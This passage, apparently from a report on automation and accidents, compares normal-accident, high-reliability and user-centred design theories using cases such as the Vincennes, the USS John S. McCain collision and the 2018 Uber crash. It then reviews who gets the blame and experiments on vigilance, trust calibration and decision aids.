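Sociologists and political scientists look beyond the operator for causes, to the system as a whole. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will happen, however careful the staff are, in systems that are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one event leads to the next before anyone can stop it.

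Scott Sagan tested this argument against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida. Its operators were running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a real satellite rose over the horizon. Either event alone would probably have caused little trouble. Sagan also argued that extra safeguards can make a system more complicated, and that organisations learn slowly from near misses because their members have reasons to hide them.

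Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. On American aircraft carriers they found constant training, several people checking each landing, and junior sailors with the authority to stop one. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. The crew stopped flying to search for it, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the crew. Critics object that the researchers chose organisations with good records and generous budgets.

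Jeffrey Ding thinks both schools start too late, after the equipment has reached its users. His *Machine Failing* traces accidents, including those involving the *Vincennes* and Dhahran, to developers writing software without hearing from the people who will operate it. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* fits this argument. Its crew became confused about which touch screen controlled the steering, and the ship collided with a tanker off Singapore, killing ten sailors. Crews surveyed by the Navy afterwards asked for mechanical throttles, and the Navy decided to fit them. Better training might also have prevented the collision, so the case does not rule out the Berkeley explanation.

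Each theory predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Complex, tightly coupled systems | Accidents continue after better training and user testing, often where safeguards interact |
| Weak practices in a unit | Units with the same equipment and workload have very different rates of error |
| Users shut out of software design | Similar systems fail less when users test early versions and developers act on their complaints |

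The cases in earlier sections support different theories. The Dhahran failure came from one simple fault, so it fits Ding's theory much better than Perrow's. In Hawley's version of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the standby order interacted with automatic mode in a way the director had not expected, as Perrow and Sagan would predict. The poorly trained team on the *Gettysburg* fits the Berkeley account.

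But these are almost all accidents or alarms, and after an accident an investigator can usually find a complicated interaction, a poor habit and an ignored complaint. A fair comparison would also need the near misses, the batteries and ships where nothing went wrong, and how many chances each battery or ship had to make a mistake. An army could get better evidence by having users help redesign the software for some units first, then testing those units and the rest with the same unexpected faults.

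### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what the machine did. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

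A civilian case shows both the strength and the limits of her argument. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking during tests. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. However, she had been watching a programme on her phone when her job was to watch the road.

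Commanders and operators in war make real choices. Rogers took the *Vincennes* into Iranian waters, and no display made him do so. Officers also accept command knowing that they will answer for their crews. If investigators always blamed a designer, a careless commander would have less reason to check anything.

Operators did not consistently take the blame in the military cases. The Navy removed the *Stark*'s captain but disciplined nobody over the *Vincennes*, and the Army board's proposed reprimand for the Patriot director met resistance. Blame seems fair when a person could realistically have noticed the error and had the power to stop it. By that test, a driver looking at a phone is more responsible than an officer who has ten seconds to act while several posts report the same false missile. The people who gave that officer ten seconds and a short training course may also be responsible,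 but investigators seldom examine their decisions as closely.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Breaks and feedback** helped people keep watch in simple tasks. Mackworth's participants kept up their performance when they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, or when he told them about each hit and miss. Wolfe's team later found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when people searched for rare targets. Real supervisors seldom get such feedback, because nobody knows at the time which warnings they missed. Airports provide some by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

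**Telling users how reliable the machine is** helps them adjust how much they rely on it. In a 2009 experiment by Lu Wang and colleagues, 24 people used a simulated rifle-mounted identification aid that queried a transponder on a soldier's helmet. As with aircraft IFF, no reply meant "unknown", not "enemy". Participants who were told how often "unknown" soldiers were hostile adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out. A maker can supply that figure only if the proportion of friendly soldiers stays roughly the same, and it may change from one battle to the next.

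**Practising with machine failures** reduces complacency but doesn't remove it. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who were given wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence, though still not all of it. This agrees with Hawley's criticism of Patriot training.

Making people accountable had mixed results. Students who expected to justify their accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. Holding the professional pilots accountable in the same way did not help, according to Mosier and colleagues, although pilots who already felt more responsible made fewer errors. Adding a second person did not help either, since two-person crews in similar simulator tests missed about as much as people working alone.

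**Asking people for their answer first** keeps the machine from influencing it. But students in Dzindolet's study answered first and then refused to rely on a computer that was better than they were. They under-relied on it less when they were shown the computer's results, either after each picture or at the end.

**Showing people the evidence instead of a recommendation** can reduce the harm from a machine's errors. In a 2007 simulation, Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly artillery. The computer either recommended a match or only listed information such as distances, and it was right 80% or 60% of the time. When the 80% version was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than lists did. With the 60% version, both kinds of help did harm when they were wrong. In a later test with 17 people who reassigned reconnaissance aircraft, showing the circumstances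 behind a recommendation reduced the harm from its errors.

Explanations are less dependable. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make users check the answer themselves. Such checks take time, whereas reliable automation sped up decisions in Rovira's targeting task.
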